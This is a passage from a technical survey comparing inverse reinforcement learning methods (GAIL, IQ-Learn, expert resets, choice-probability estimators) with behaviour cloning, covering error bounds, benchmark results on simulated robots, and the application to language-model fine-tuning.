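Here ε_c is the fraction of recorded decisions the classifier gets wrong, ε_Q is the error from estimating the feature totals, R_max is the largest absolute reward, and C is a number of at least 1 that grows if other policies can reach states the expert rarely visits. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, ε_Q = 0 and ε_c = 0.01, the bound is at least 198, and the largest possible loss is 200. The theorem is therefore informative only if the classifier is almost perfect.

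*A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews a similar shortcut that control engineers use for deterministic systems. An optimal trajectory satisfies certain equations at every step, and for suitable cost functions these equations are linear in the unknown weights. The learner solves one quadratic program to find the weights under which the demonstration violates these equations least. Most of these methods ignore limits such as a maximum steering angle. If a driver turned no further because the wheel was at its limit, the learner would wrongly attribute this to the driver's preferences.

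### A few policy steps at a time

On large problems, the usual approach is to keep both loops but stop the inner one early. The best-known example is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016. Like AIRL, it trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's choices from the learner's, and it rewards the policy for choices that look like the expert's. After a few policy updates, the learner collects new trajectories and trains the discriminator again.

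The discriminator's output is the probability that a given state and action came from the expert. If the discriminator is perfect, this is

(expert's frequency) / (expert's frequency + learner's frequency)

Suppose the expert spends 60 percent of the time in the middle lane, the learner spends 90 percent there, and both spend the rest in the right lane. The discriminator's output is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4 for the middle lane and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 for the right lane, so the policy shifts to the right. Once the frequencies agree, the output is 0.5 everywhere. The final discriminator therefore no longer distinguishes good behaviour from bad, and a user cannot use it as a reward for another road.

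Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, also alternate small steps but end up with a reward. Each iteration of their method has three steps:

1. Improve the policy once under the current reward.
2. Take one trajectory from the expert and generate one with the new policy.
3. Raise the reward along the expert's trajectory and lower it along the learner's.

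With a linear reward, the third step moves the weights by the difference between the two trajectories' feature totals. In the earlier example of a driver who prefers the middle lane, stopping the solver halfway distorted the reward because the solver started afresh each time. Here the policy carries over from one iteration to the next, and it would converge to the best policy for the reward if the reward stayed fixed.

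The reward has to change slowly enough for the policy to track it. In the proof, each policy step multiplies the existing error in the policy's value estimates by at most γ, and each reward step adds an error proportional to its size. The errors can therefore build up to 1/(1−γ) times what a single reward step adds, or 100 times for γ = 0.99, so a longer horizon requires smaller reward steps.

Zeng and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the average distance between the policy and the best policy for the current reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K iterations, as does the average squared gradient of the likelihood. Reducing either tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many iterations. If the reward is linear, the method approaches the best possible weights, but with a neural network it may settle on a reward that is only locally optimal.

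Zeng and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robots, using one expert trajectory for each. The table gives average scores over six runs. The two columns before the expert's show the two versions of their method. f-IRL is an earlier method that learns a reward that depends only on the state.

| Robot | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | Reward on states | Reward on states and actions | Expert |
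|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The better of the two versions scored highest on every robot, but on four of the five its lead over f-IRL was under 3 percent. f-IRL also ran in a single loop but had no convergence proof, so the theory is a clearer advance than the scores. Zeng and colleagues trained every method until it converged, so the table shows that small steps can produce good policies but not how much computation they save. Their method needs to interact with the environment throughout training.

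*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, by Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020), goes further than GAIL and drops the policy-improvement steps. It builds the discriminator out of two policies, the one that generated the learner's latest trajectories and a new one that can be trained. For a given trajectory, the discriminator's output is

(new policy's probability) / (new policy's probability + old policy's probability)

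The transition probabilities cancel, as they do in relative entropy IRL. The discriminator best separates the expert's trajectories from the learner's when the new policy assigns the expert's trajectories the same probability as the expert does. Training the discriminator therefore also trains the policy, which then generates the next batch of trajectories.

Long trajectories make this classifier overconfident. If the new policy is 10 percent more likely than the old one to take each of 100 actions, the classifier outputs 0.9999. Barde and colleagues also tried cutting trajectories into short windows, down to a single step. Using single steps assumes that the learner and the expert visit the same states, which is false until the learner has succeeded. The method also doesn't produce a separate reward.

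A learner that watches an opponent may have to update its estimate during the demonstration. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) update both the cost function and the policy after every observed action, so they don't have to store whole trajectories. Their update uses the curvature of the loss, much as a Kalman filter does when it tracks a moving object. They report faster convergence than several leading IRL methods on benchmark tasks. To make these updates possible, they minimise an upper bound on the usual maximum-entropy loss instead of the loss itself. Representing the full curvature also takes a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which means a million entries for a network with 1,000 parameters.

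### A value function in place of a reward

SQIL, published by Reddy and colleagues in 2020, fixes the reward in advance at 1 for every step in the expert's recordings and 0 for every step the learner takes, so one run of reinforcement learning replaces the two loops. Barde and colleagues point out that the learner's steps still get a reward of 0 when it starts to behave like the expert, so the average reward for expert-like behaviour falls. This can destabilise training so much that the user has to stop it early.

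IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues published in 2021, learns neither a separate reward nor a separate policy. It learns a Q-function, which gives the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For an expert of the maximum-entropy kind, the policy follows directly, because the probability of an action is proportional to e^Q(s, a). The reward follows as well:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s′|s, a) · V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ e^Q(s, a)

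Garg and colleagues' method, IQ-Learn, replaces the two nested problems with a single optimization problem over Q-functions. Zeng and colleagues, who propose a competing method, describe IQ-Learn as effective at imitation in the environment where it was trained.

A Q-function mixes the reward with the dynamics. If the walker loses 25 points for a fall, the cliff path has a Q-value of −7.5, of which −2.5 comes from the 10 percent risk of a fall. A railing would raise the correct value to −5, but the learner can't tell from the stored −7.5 how much of it came from the risk. To recover the reward, the learner has to subtract the expected value of the next state, so errors in Q and in the transitions both affect the result. Swamy and colleagues object that such methods use samples and computation to learn the dynamics and then filter them out. They also doubt that the recovered rewards would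 agree if the demonstrations came from environments with different dynamics.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on the four-legged robot from the AIRL experiments. They learned a reward from the intact robot and used it to train one with disabled legs. Training with the true reward gave a score of 320, their own learned reward gave 188, f-IRL's 156 and AIRL's 130. IQ-Learn's reward gave −1. The other three methods learned rewards for states only, which makes transfer easier, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of learning the reward through a Q-function. Zeng and colleagues also found IQ-Learn unstable and couldn't reproduce its published scores on two of the five robots, so a better-tuned version might have scored higher.

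### Starting where the expert has been

Swamy and colleagues avoid most of the exponentially long search for rewards by starting the learner in states from the expert's recordings.

The first algorithm, MMDP, works backwards from the last decision. It places the learner in a state that the expert reached just before the end, tries random actions, and chooses a policy for that step that scores about the same as the expert's under every candidate reward. It then moves back one step and again tries random actions, following the policies it has already learned for the later steps. On the tree with 20 decisions and four actions, this takes about 80 trials, four for each decision, whereas blind search may need 10¹².

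MMDP needs a separate policy for every time step, while a second algorithm, NRMM, learns one policy for all of them. NRMM places the learner at a random moment from the recordings, tries a random action and then follows the current policy to the end. The results show which actions lead to good outcomes under the current reward, and the learner updates its policy using all the results so far.

For both algorithms, Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of interactions per iteration grows at most in proportion to T³|A|²/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, where T is the number of steps, |A| the number of actions and ε the permitted training error. This bound is polynomial but can still be very large. Reducing MMDP's loss on the 20-step tree to half the maximum return requires an ε of about 0.001. Without constants and the logarithm, the formula then gives 1.6 × 10¹² interactions over all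 20 iterations, slightly more than blind search. With 40 steps it gives 4 × 10¹⁴, compared with 10²⁴ for blind search, so the bound improves on blind search only at longer horizons.

ε must be small because errors can compound. An early mistake may take the learner to states the expert never visited, where training never started, so the loss in return over T steps can be as large as ε·T². If rewards are at most 1 and ε is 0.001, the loss can reach 10 points over 100 steps and 1,000 points over 1,000 steps. For standard IRL, which trains from the ordinary starting states, the same average error causes a loss of at most 1 point over 1,000 steps.

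A third algorithm, FILTER, combines the two approaches. With probability α it starts the learner in an expert state, and otherwise it runs a normal trip from the beginning. Swamy and colleagues tested it on locomotion tasks and large mazes for simulated robots, with 25 expert demonstrations per task. In the locomotion tasks, the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. On four of the five tasks, FILTER beat both behavioural cloning and a much-improved version of GAIL, and it needed fewer interactions than the improved GAIL to reach good policies.

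The best α depended on the task. In the mazes, where exploration is hardest, starting every trip in an expert state worked best. For locomotion, an even mix worked better, possibly because the robot must also learn to speed up from rest before it can copy the expert's gait.

Most simulators can place the learner in any chosen state, but nobody can put a real car back into the middle of a lane change at full speed. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren et al., 2024) removes the need to place the learner in chosen states. The learner always starts normally, but its policy updates use a mixture of its own experience and the expert's recordings, which direct it towards good states. On simulated robot tasks, this needed far fewer interactions than standard IRL. The learner still has to interact with the environment, so the method doesn't help where trial and error would be dangerous.

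### Cheaper planning

The outer loop can also use potential-based shaping to choose a reward that is easier to optimise but has the same best policy. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the end of a corridor, for example, a solver that explores at random gets no feedback until it arrives. Shaping assigns each state s a number h(s), called its potential. If h(s) equals the best achievable return from s, every step away from the goal immediately earns a negative reward.

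Cooke and colleagues derived a potential that should make a reward especially easy for common solvers to optimise. It is the average of the best achievable return from a state and the return from taking the best first action and then acting at random. On their 5 × 5 grid, DQN reached the best policy faster with the shaped reward, averaged over 500 runs. But computing this potential requires the best achievable return, and finding that already amounts to solving the control problem. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an IRL algorithm could use its current estimates instead. They did not test that version, so the experiment shows that some rewards are easier to optimise than others, but not yet that IRL can find them with little computation.

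For Google Maps, Barnes and colleagues combined two planners. A shortest-route algorithm first computes the cost of the best route to the destination from every point on the map. A limited number (H) of maximum-entropy sweeps then refines these costs. The resulting policy allows variation in the driver's next H choices and assumes the single best route after that. With H = 0 this is the fast single-route planner, and as H grows it approaches full maximum-entropy IRL.

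For a driver 300 road segments from home, the planner with H = 10 needs ten sweeps after the shortest-route search, while full maximum-entropy IRL needs at least 300. Barnes and colleagues call this method receding horizon inverse planning, and it produced the policy behind the 16 to 24 percent improvement in route quality. It needs a very fast planner for the distant part of the problem, which is available for road maps but not for most robot tasks.

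Some robots can use another kind of fast planner. Cao and colleagues use differential dynamic programming, which improves a trajectory by repeatedly replacing the dynamics and costs with simpler approximations around it. The computation grows only linearly with the number of time steps. The outer loop also requires the derivative of the best trajectory with respect to the cost parameters. Differentiating through dozens of solver iterations would take a prohibitive amount of memory, but Cao and colleagues show that one more pass can compute the derivative from matrices the solver already produces. They tested the method on four simulated robots and a real quadrotor. The method requires smooth, deterministic dynamics that are known except for a few parameters.

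### From choice probabilities to rewards

Of the methods from 2025 and 2026, the one that removes the most computation draws on economics. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that researchers can infer the differences in value between people's options from the probabilities of their choices, and so estimate preferences without repeatedly solving the decision problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification And A Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) builds on this result by using a classifier to estimate the probability of each action and then regressions to recover the reward.

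Readers who can quit a story at any time provide a simple example. For a maximum-entropy reader, the difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If readers quit after chapter 5 with probability 0.1, and quitting has a value of zero, reading on is worth log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. After chapter 6 they quit with probability 0.2, so the value of reaching the end of that chapter is −log 0.2 = 1.61. With γ = 0.9, the reward for reading chapter 6 is 2.20 − 0.9 × 1.61 = 0.75. The calculation requires no planning and no guesses at the reward.

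It is this short because quitting ends the story. If the reference action a₀ has a reward of zero but the process continues, the value of a state satisfies

V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γ · Σ P(s′|s, a₀) · V(s′)

This is the equation for evaluating one fixed policy, "always take a₀", with −log π(a₀|s) as its reward. A regression can estimate the average on the right from recorded transitions, and repeating the regression brings V closer to the solution. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 can take about 690 rounds, as many as value iteration needs. But the learner goes through these rounds only once, instead of once for every guess at the reward.

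*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) adds confidence intervals. It also shows that the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which transfers badly to new dynamics when used as a reward, gives the correct difference in return between any two policies under the original dynamics. This works because all the rewards that explain the behaviour differ only by shaping terms, which cancel in the comparison. An analyst can therefore estimate how much better one policy would be for the decision-maker than another without fixing the reward of any action.

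The 2026 theory assumes a finite set of actions, a known discount factor, and an expert who takes every action with some minimum probability. The method uses the logarithms of action probabilities, so small errors in estimating rare actions can have large effects. If the true probability of quitting is 1 percent and the classifier estimates 2 percent, the value of that point in the story is off by 0.69, almost as much as the whole reward for chapter 6. The recordings must also show what happens after the reference action, and they will contain few examples if the expert rarely takes it.

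Computing behaviour under new conditions can still require a control solver. If a paywall charges readers the equivalent of 1 point for chapter 6 alone, the value of reading on falls from 2.20 to 1.20, and the probability of quitting rises from 10 to 23 percent. If the paywall also charges a point for every later chapter, the value of each one changes, and the publisher has to solve the reader's control problem again for every pricing scheme it wants to compare.

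## When learning a reward beats copying: later theory and experiments

Faster algorithms reduce the computation needed to learn a reward, but cloning a policy takes even less. Learning the reward is worthwhile only if it leads to a better policy, or an equally good one from fewer demonstrations. The 2004 experiments couldn't settle whether it does, because their supervised baselines were weak and had no access to the dynamics. Later researchers have worked out how the losses of both approaches grow with task length, and a few have compared the two experimentally.

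### How a clone's mistakes add up

Suppose a cloned driver chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step, in the kinds of situations the expert recorded. If each mistake cost one point and had no further effect, a trip of T steps would lose about εT points. But a mistake can also take the car somewhere the expert never went, where the clone has nothing to copy. In the worst case it never finds its way back and loses a point at every remaining step. The expected loss is then

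Σ (1 − (1−ε)ᵗ) ≈ εT²/2

where the sum runs from step 1 to step T. Each term is the probability that the clone has gone wrong by step t, and the approximation holds while εT is small. For ε = 0.001, the loss is 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the trip nearly quadruples it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on a clone's loss that grows with the square of the horizon. They proposed two algorithms in which the expert is in control at first and the learned policy gradually takes over. These did better than cloning on a 3D racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert. Like DAgger, they need the expert to take part in training.

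The quadratic bound limits the loss for a known error rate, but it does not predict that rate from the number of demonstrations. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that, in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that the loss can be this large, a clone copies the expert perfectly after a single demonstration.

### What a learner gains by trying out its policy

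*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies imitation methods by what they try to match. Cloning compares the learner's actions with the expert's in the states recorded from the expert. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, maximum-entropy IRL and GAIL instead run the learner's policy and compare the reward it collects with the expert's, using the candidate reward that makes the difference largest. If an average error of ε per step remains after training, the loss over T steps is at most proportional to εT² for cloning and to εT for the methods that run the policy.

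In their cliff example, one wrong action at the first step leaves the learner at the bottom, where it loses a point per step for the rest of the trip. With T = 100, a clone that takes the wrong action there 10 percent of the time loses about 10 points per trip on average. Its average error is only 0.001, because it makes no mistakes at the other 99 recorded steps. An IRL method would compare whole trips, including the time spent at the bottom, so the same policy would have an average error of about 0.1. An IRL learner with an average error of 0.001 would fall on only about one trip in a thousand and lose about 0.1 points per trip on average.

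This comparison makes IRL look better than it is, because the same ε is much harder to reach when it covers the whole trip. Either learner must avoid the cliff on 99.9 percent of trips to lose only 0.1 points. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that where mistakes are irreversible, keeping the loss linear may require an error rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and that reward matching is no "silver bullet" for such problems. Reward matching also brings back the potentially exponential search for rewards.

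By running its policy, the learner does find out which mistakes matter. Cloning gives an error at the cliff edge the same weight as an error on open ground. A learner that can't be accurate everywhere would do better to be most accurate near the edge, and it can discover this from the falls its errors there cause.

The gain is smaller if the expert can recover from mistakes. For DAgger, the loss is at most about εhT, where h is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to undo any single mistake. If a driver who drifts can return to the lane within five steps, then with ε = 0.001 the bound over 1,000 steps is about 5 points, compared with all 1,000 for cloning. But DAgger relies on the expert to show the learner how to recover, while an IRL method has to work this out from the reward and its own experience.

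### What a known model is worth

Rajaraman and colleagues asked how much any method can learn from N recorded trips in an MDP with |S| states. In their setting, the expert's policy can change from one step to the next, so seeing what the expert does in a state at step 10 doesn't show what it does there at step 11. At any given step, the probability of being in a state that the recordings don't cover is at most about |S|/N. The probability of having gone wrong by step t is therefore up to |S|t/N, and summing this over a trip of T steps gives a loss of about |S|T²/N, ignoring constants.

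Rajaraman and colleagues proved that cloning a deterministic expert achieves this rate and that no method can improve on it in the worst case without knowing the dynamics. This limit applies even to methods such as DAgger, which can act in the environment for N episodes and ask the expert which action to take along the way.

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can do better than one that doesn't. The algorithm MIMIC-MD copies the expert in the states the recordings cover. In other states, it uses the transition probabilities to choose actions that bring the learner's visits as close as possible to the expert's. For a deterministic expert, this reduces the loss to about |S|T^(3/2)/N. With 20 states and 100 steps, getting within one point of the expert takes on the order of 20,000 recorded trips if the learner knows the transition probabilities and 200,000 if it doesn't.

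A sequel by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, showed that the power 3/2 of T is the best possible once an MDP has at least three states. With two states, the loss grows only in proportion to T, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper illustrates the value of knowing the dynamics with a car that has left the road. To steer it back, the learner needs to know where its actions lead.

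MIMIC-MD never estimates the expert's reward. It is close to the fairer baseline missing from the 2004 gridworld experiment, a memoriser that plans its way back to familiar cells. So these results measure the benefit of having a model of the dynamics, which is not specific to IRL.

IRL's assumption that the expert is optimal for some reward can reduce the loss further. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the assumption doesn't help in the worst case if the dynamics are unknown. But with known dynamics, three states and a reward only at the last step, an algorithm that uses the assumption has a loss of about 1/N, however long the trip. Without it, no algorithm can reliably get below about √T/N, which is ten times larger for a trip of 100 steps. So far, the proof covers only very small problems.

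In 2020, Xu and colleagues found a trade-off between GAIL and cloning for tasks with a discount factor γ. GAIL's error bound grows with 1/(1−γ) and shrinks with 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations, while cloning's grows with 1/(1−γ)² and shrinks with 1/N. For γ = 0.99, and ignoring all other factors, GAIL has the lower bound up to 10,000 demonstrations and cloning has it after that.

### Counting trips instead of steps

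Cloning's reputation for quadratic losses may be partly undeserved. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) counted trips with at least one mistake by the clone rather than individual mistaken steps. If the clone would choose the expert's action at every step of a trip, it earns what the expert earns. Its average loss is therefore at most R, the largest possible return, times the probability of at least one disagreement per trip. Covariate shift does not increase this probability, which is the same whether the expert or the clone is driving because their trips are identical up to the first disagreement.

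A thousand demonstrations can be enough to make disagreement with the expert rare. Suppose the learner chooses among a million deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. A policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere on at least 2 percent of trips has a probability of at most 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion, of matching all 1,000 recorded trips. Among a million candidates, the chance that any such policy matches them all is below 0.2 percent. A policy that fits the recordings will therefore almost certainly lose less than 2 percent of the largest possible return. That is less than 2 points on a trip of 100 steps worth up to a point each, and less than 20 on a trip of 1,000 steps. The loss grows at most in proportion to the horizon, rather than to its square.

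In practice, the learner minimises the logarithmic loss, the sum of −log π(a|s) over the recorded decisions. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ

loss ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With a million policies, 1,000 trips and δ = 0.05, the bound is 14 percent of R. The logarithmic loss also tolerates imperfect training. If training stops slightly short of the best fit, the error this adds doesn't grow with T beyond its effect on R, whereas a method that counts wrong actions can lose an extra factor of T.

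The choice of loss can matter for other reasons too. In a toy problem from Swamy and colleagues, an expert flies a drone past trees, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that tries to match the average action flies straight into a tree. DAgger doesn't help, because it averages the expert's corrections in the same way. The logarithmic loss would let a suitably flexible policy put half its probability on each side, so a better supervised learner could avoid this failure without learning a reward.

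The linear result depends above all on realizability, the assumption that the expert's policy is among the candidates. The number of candidates also must not grow with the horizon T, which is roughly true if the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If the learner instead picks a separate policy for each step from a million options, there are 10^(6T) candidates. The logarithm of the number of candidates is then T times as large, and the loss is quadratic again when every step can earn a point. Rajaraman and colleagues allow the policy to change at every step, so their result is consistent with this one. Foster and colleagues note that virtually all practical imitation learning shares parameters between steps.

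The expert must also be deterministic. If the expert acts randomly, the error shrinks only as 1/√N, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² even if the policy shares its parameters. Foster and colleagues prove that interacting with the expert can't remove this quadratic dependence in the worst case. The dependence becomes linear in T if no single action can change the expected return by much.

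Foster and colleagues mostly compare cloning with relatives of DAgger, online methods that query the expert for more answers. These comparisons do not show that cloning makes IRL unnecessary, although the paper's title may suggest it. An IRL learner can use the environment or a model of it but has no further access to the expert. Foster and colleagues discuss this setting only briefly. They expect it to require fewer demonstrations in some situations but not all.

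Their worst-case example does apply to learners with known dynamics, because a model can't always help. Suppose each trip has a 1 in N chance of starting at an unusual junction, where two possible experts would turn different ways and the whole return depends on the turn. The chance that none of N recorded trips starts there is about 37 percent, and then even a learner with a perfect map can't tell which way the expert would turn.

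### A short list of rewards or a short list of policies

The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of candidate policies, so IRL can help by limiting the candidates to policies that are optimal or nearly optimal for some reward on a fairly short list. In their 2023 paper on expert resets, Swamy and colleagues call this "policy space structuring" and list it first among the benefits of IRL.

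The 2004 gridworld shows how many demonstrations this can save. A table that assigns one of four actions to each of 16,384 cells can represent 4¹⁶³⁸⁴ policies, a number whose natural logarithm is about 22,700. A reward with 64 weights, each rounded to one of ten values, has 10⁶⁴ possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 147. If each reward contributes one optimal policy, Foster and colleagues' formula gives a requirement of about 150 times fewer demonstrations. A supervised learner could in principle choose from the same shorter list of policies, but computing that list first would require the dynamics and a control solver.

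*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares the two kinds of list directly. Its method interacts with the environment, learns a model and looks for a policy that does well against the expert under the least favourable reward. In an environment with random outcomes, the number of demonstrations it needs grows with

log(number of rewards) / ε²

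where ε is now the permitted loss. Cloning a deterministic expert needs a number that grows with log(number of policies)/ε. If ε is a fraction of the largest return and we ignore constants, the gridworld figures favour the reward learner until the permitted loss falls below about 0.65 percent. Below that, the extra factor of 1/ε outweighs the shorter list. In a fully deterministic system, the reward learner's number also grows with only 1/ε, so it keeps its advantage.

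*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that IRL can closely reproduce the expert's distribution of trajectories, and notes that similar guarantees exist for cloning with the logarithmic loss. Both hold only if the candidate rewards, or the candidate policies for cloning, can approximate the expert well. The paper also cites a result by Foster and colleagues that cloning reaches the same rate as IRL with a policy whose log-probabilities are based on d features. If the task will stay the same, the choice between IRL and cloning therefore depends largely on whether it's easier to draw up a short list of plausible rewards or of plausible policies.

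### When no available policy matches the expert

Realizability often fails. A robot may have fewer sensors than the person it copies, or its network may be too small to represent what the person does. If the best available policy disagrees with the expert on 0.1 percent of the expert's steps, Foster and colleagues' bound for ordinary cloning includes a term of R·T times this rate, which more demonstrations don't reduce. For a trip of 100 steps worth up to 100 points, that term is 10 points.

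The logarithmic loss can remove the factor T, but only if the mismatch is measured over whole trajectories. This is a stricter requirement, because small mismatches at each step add up along a trajectory. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a newer estimator for offline imitation that doesn't assume realizability. Its guarantee gets weaker the further the expert is from the best available policy.

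An imperfect learner may do better by not copying the expert. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a track of three rows, where the goal is to stay in the top two and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner has a 10 percent chance of slipping down one row at the second step, and goes straight on after that. A learner that copies the expert stays in the middle at the first step, and loses an average of 9.9 points over 100 steps because it sometimes slips to the bottom row. A learner that tries out its whole policy can discover that moving up first is safer, since a slip then takes it only to the middle.

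This relies on the candidate rewards treating the top two rows alike. The expert never entered the top row, so the recordings can't show that it is safe. If any candidate reward penalized the top row, a cautious learner would have to avoid that row. The improvement comes from combining the learner's experience of its own flaw with a restriction on the reward.

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies imitation by learners that can't match the expert. Methods that run the policy during training have an advantage here because they train on the states the learner will reach. The paper also uses simulated control tasks to test which starting states are best for such training.

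### One hundred random MDPs

Textbooks such as that of Gammelli and colleagues present IRL as the approach that generalises better. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) tested this in *Learning from Demonstrations* on 100 randomly generated MDPs, each with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and a γ of 0.99. Every action led to one of two to five possible next states. The learner received a single expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps, and they repeated each test with 100 different trajectories per MDP.

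They compared a large-margin classifier, which copied the expert's actions, with SCIRL and relative entropy IRL. Relative entropy IRL also received 50 random trajectories of ten steps each. The score was the fraction of the expert's return that the learner lost, averaged over all starting states. For the two IRL methods, an exact solver used the true dynamics to turn the learned reward into a policy. The classifier didn't use the dynamics.

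The outcome depended on the true reward. Piot and colleagues tried three kinds: a random reward for each state-action pair, a sparse reward that was zero for at least 98% of pairs, and a random reward that depended only on the state. They then changed each MDP's transition probabilities 50 times, keeping the same possible next states. For comparison, they also ran the expert's exact old policy in the changed MDPs, since no method that only copies the old behaviour can be expected to do better.

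| True reward | Same dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Random for every state and action | Cloning better as the recordings get longer | Cloning still better |
| Sparse | IRL better | With enough data, IRL beats a perfect copy of the old policy |
| Depends only on the state | IRL better | IRL beats a perfect copy with less data |

Piot and colleagues suggest that when every action has its own reward, the immediate reward largely determines the best choice. A wrong action does little lasting harm because the next state offers similar rewards. The IRL learner also has many reward values to estimate. An MDP with 75 states and seven or eight actions has about 560, compared with 75 if the reward depends only on the state and at most about 11 nonzero values if it is sparse.

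With a sparse or state-only reward, the value of an action depends mostly on where it leads. A wrong action can then take the learner off the expert's path and away from the rewards, much as in the cliff example. Changing the dynamics also hurt the old policy more under these rewards, because the expert's choices had depended on long sequences of transitions and the changes altered every transition.

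The classifier had a separate entry for every state and action, so, like the 2004 memoriser, it could only guess in an unfamiliar state. But this test is fairer to supervised learning than the gridworld was, because neighbouring states in a random MDP don't behave alike, so a more sophisticated classifier would have had nothing to generalise from. For the same reason, the results are weak evidence about robots or cars, where similar states usually call for similar actions.

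Before running the experiments, Piot and colleagues had compared error bounds and concluded that estimating a reward only adds errors. If a classifier gets a fraction ε of the expert's decisions wrong, its loss is at most

2 · R_max · ε / (1−γ)²

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. SCIRL's bound is about the same at best. The experiments contradicted this conclusion for two of the three kinds of reward, which isn't surprising. With γ = 0.99, the classifier's bound reaches the largest possible loss at an error rate of 1 percent, so it is as uninformative as SCIRL's. SCIRL's bound also concerns the return under the learned reward instead of the true one, so the two formulas don't measure the same thing.

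The results after the change in dynamics are the most direct evidence for IRL's central promise. The IRL methods received the new transition probabilities and the cloned policy did not, but a cloned policy has no way of using them, whereas IRL can use them to compute a new policy from the learned reward. The experiment did not test how well IRL would do with an inaccurate model of the changed environment.

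### Simulated robots

Cloning is a much stronger competitor on standard simulated robots than it was in the gridworld. In 2021, Swamy and colleagues found that with enough data it reached the expert's performance on both robots they tested, and they concluded that there was little covariate shift. On one of the robots, Half-Cheetah, a reward-matching method learned a strong policy from far fewer demonstrations.

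The 2023 tests of FILTER, the method with expert resets that beat cloning on most tasks, included random actions in the locomotion tasks because simple cloning already matched the expert with the 25 demonstrations used per task. The expert's recordings contained no such disturbances.

The disturbances favour methods that train by acting in the environment. FILTER was trained with them throughout and could learn to recover, while the clone was exposed to them only in the final test. The test is relevant because a real robot may well face unexpected pushes. But it shows the benefit of practising under the test conditions, and the learned reward only makes that practice possible without the expert. A fairer comparison would use a clone trained on recordings of an expert coping with the same disturbances.

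The two maze tasks had no random actions, and a clone has to follow long routes in them. Swamy and colleagues report that their clones did significantly better on these mazes than is usual in the literature. In published comparisons generally, part of an apparent advantage for IRL can therefore come from a poorly trained clone.

Foster and colleagues tested how cloning scales with the horizon. They cloned a simulated walker and a player of the Atari game Beamrider, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps, and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return stayed the same. As the horizon grew, the clone's loss hardly changed for the walker and fell slightly for Beamrider. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer demonstrations help because they contain more recorded decisions. The clones had the same network architecture as the experts, which guarantees realizability. The experiments show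 that a clone's loss need not grow with the horizon, but they don't show that cloning beats IRL, because they included no IRL method.

### Language models

A language model trained on example answers is also a clone. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the expert is whoever wrote the examples. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* notes that next-token prediction can count as imitation learning. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way of training a model on such answers, minimises the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues analysed and uses the same parameters at every token.

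The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a familiar weakness of copying: the model continues the expert's text during training but its own text in use. At an error rate of 0.1 percent per token, 39 percent of 500-token answers contain at least one error. Whether this matters depends on the task, since one wrong symbol can invalidate a proof, while a clumsy phrase does little harm to the rest of an essay.

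When IRL is applied to language, the dynamics are known exactly, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. The learner needs no physical experiments, and it can return to any point in an answer and try another continuation. The reward is the difficult part, because nobody has a short list of features that determines whether an answer is good.

Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a small language task. The expert, a small transformer, received the start of a string containing three types of bracket and had to close every bracket correctly in a fixed number of symbols. The clone had the same architecture and learned from strings the expert had completed. For a fixed number of examples, the clone's loss rose with the length of the completion, even though the whole string earned a single reward of 1 or 0 and the parameters were shared across steps.

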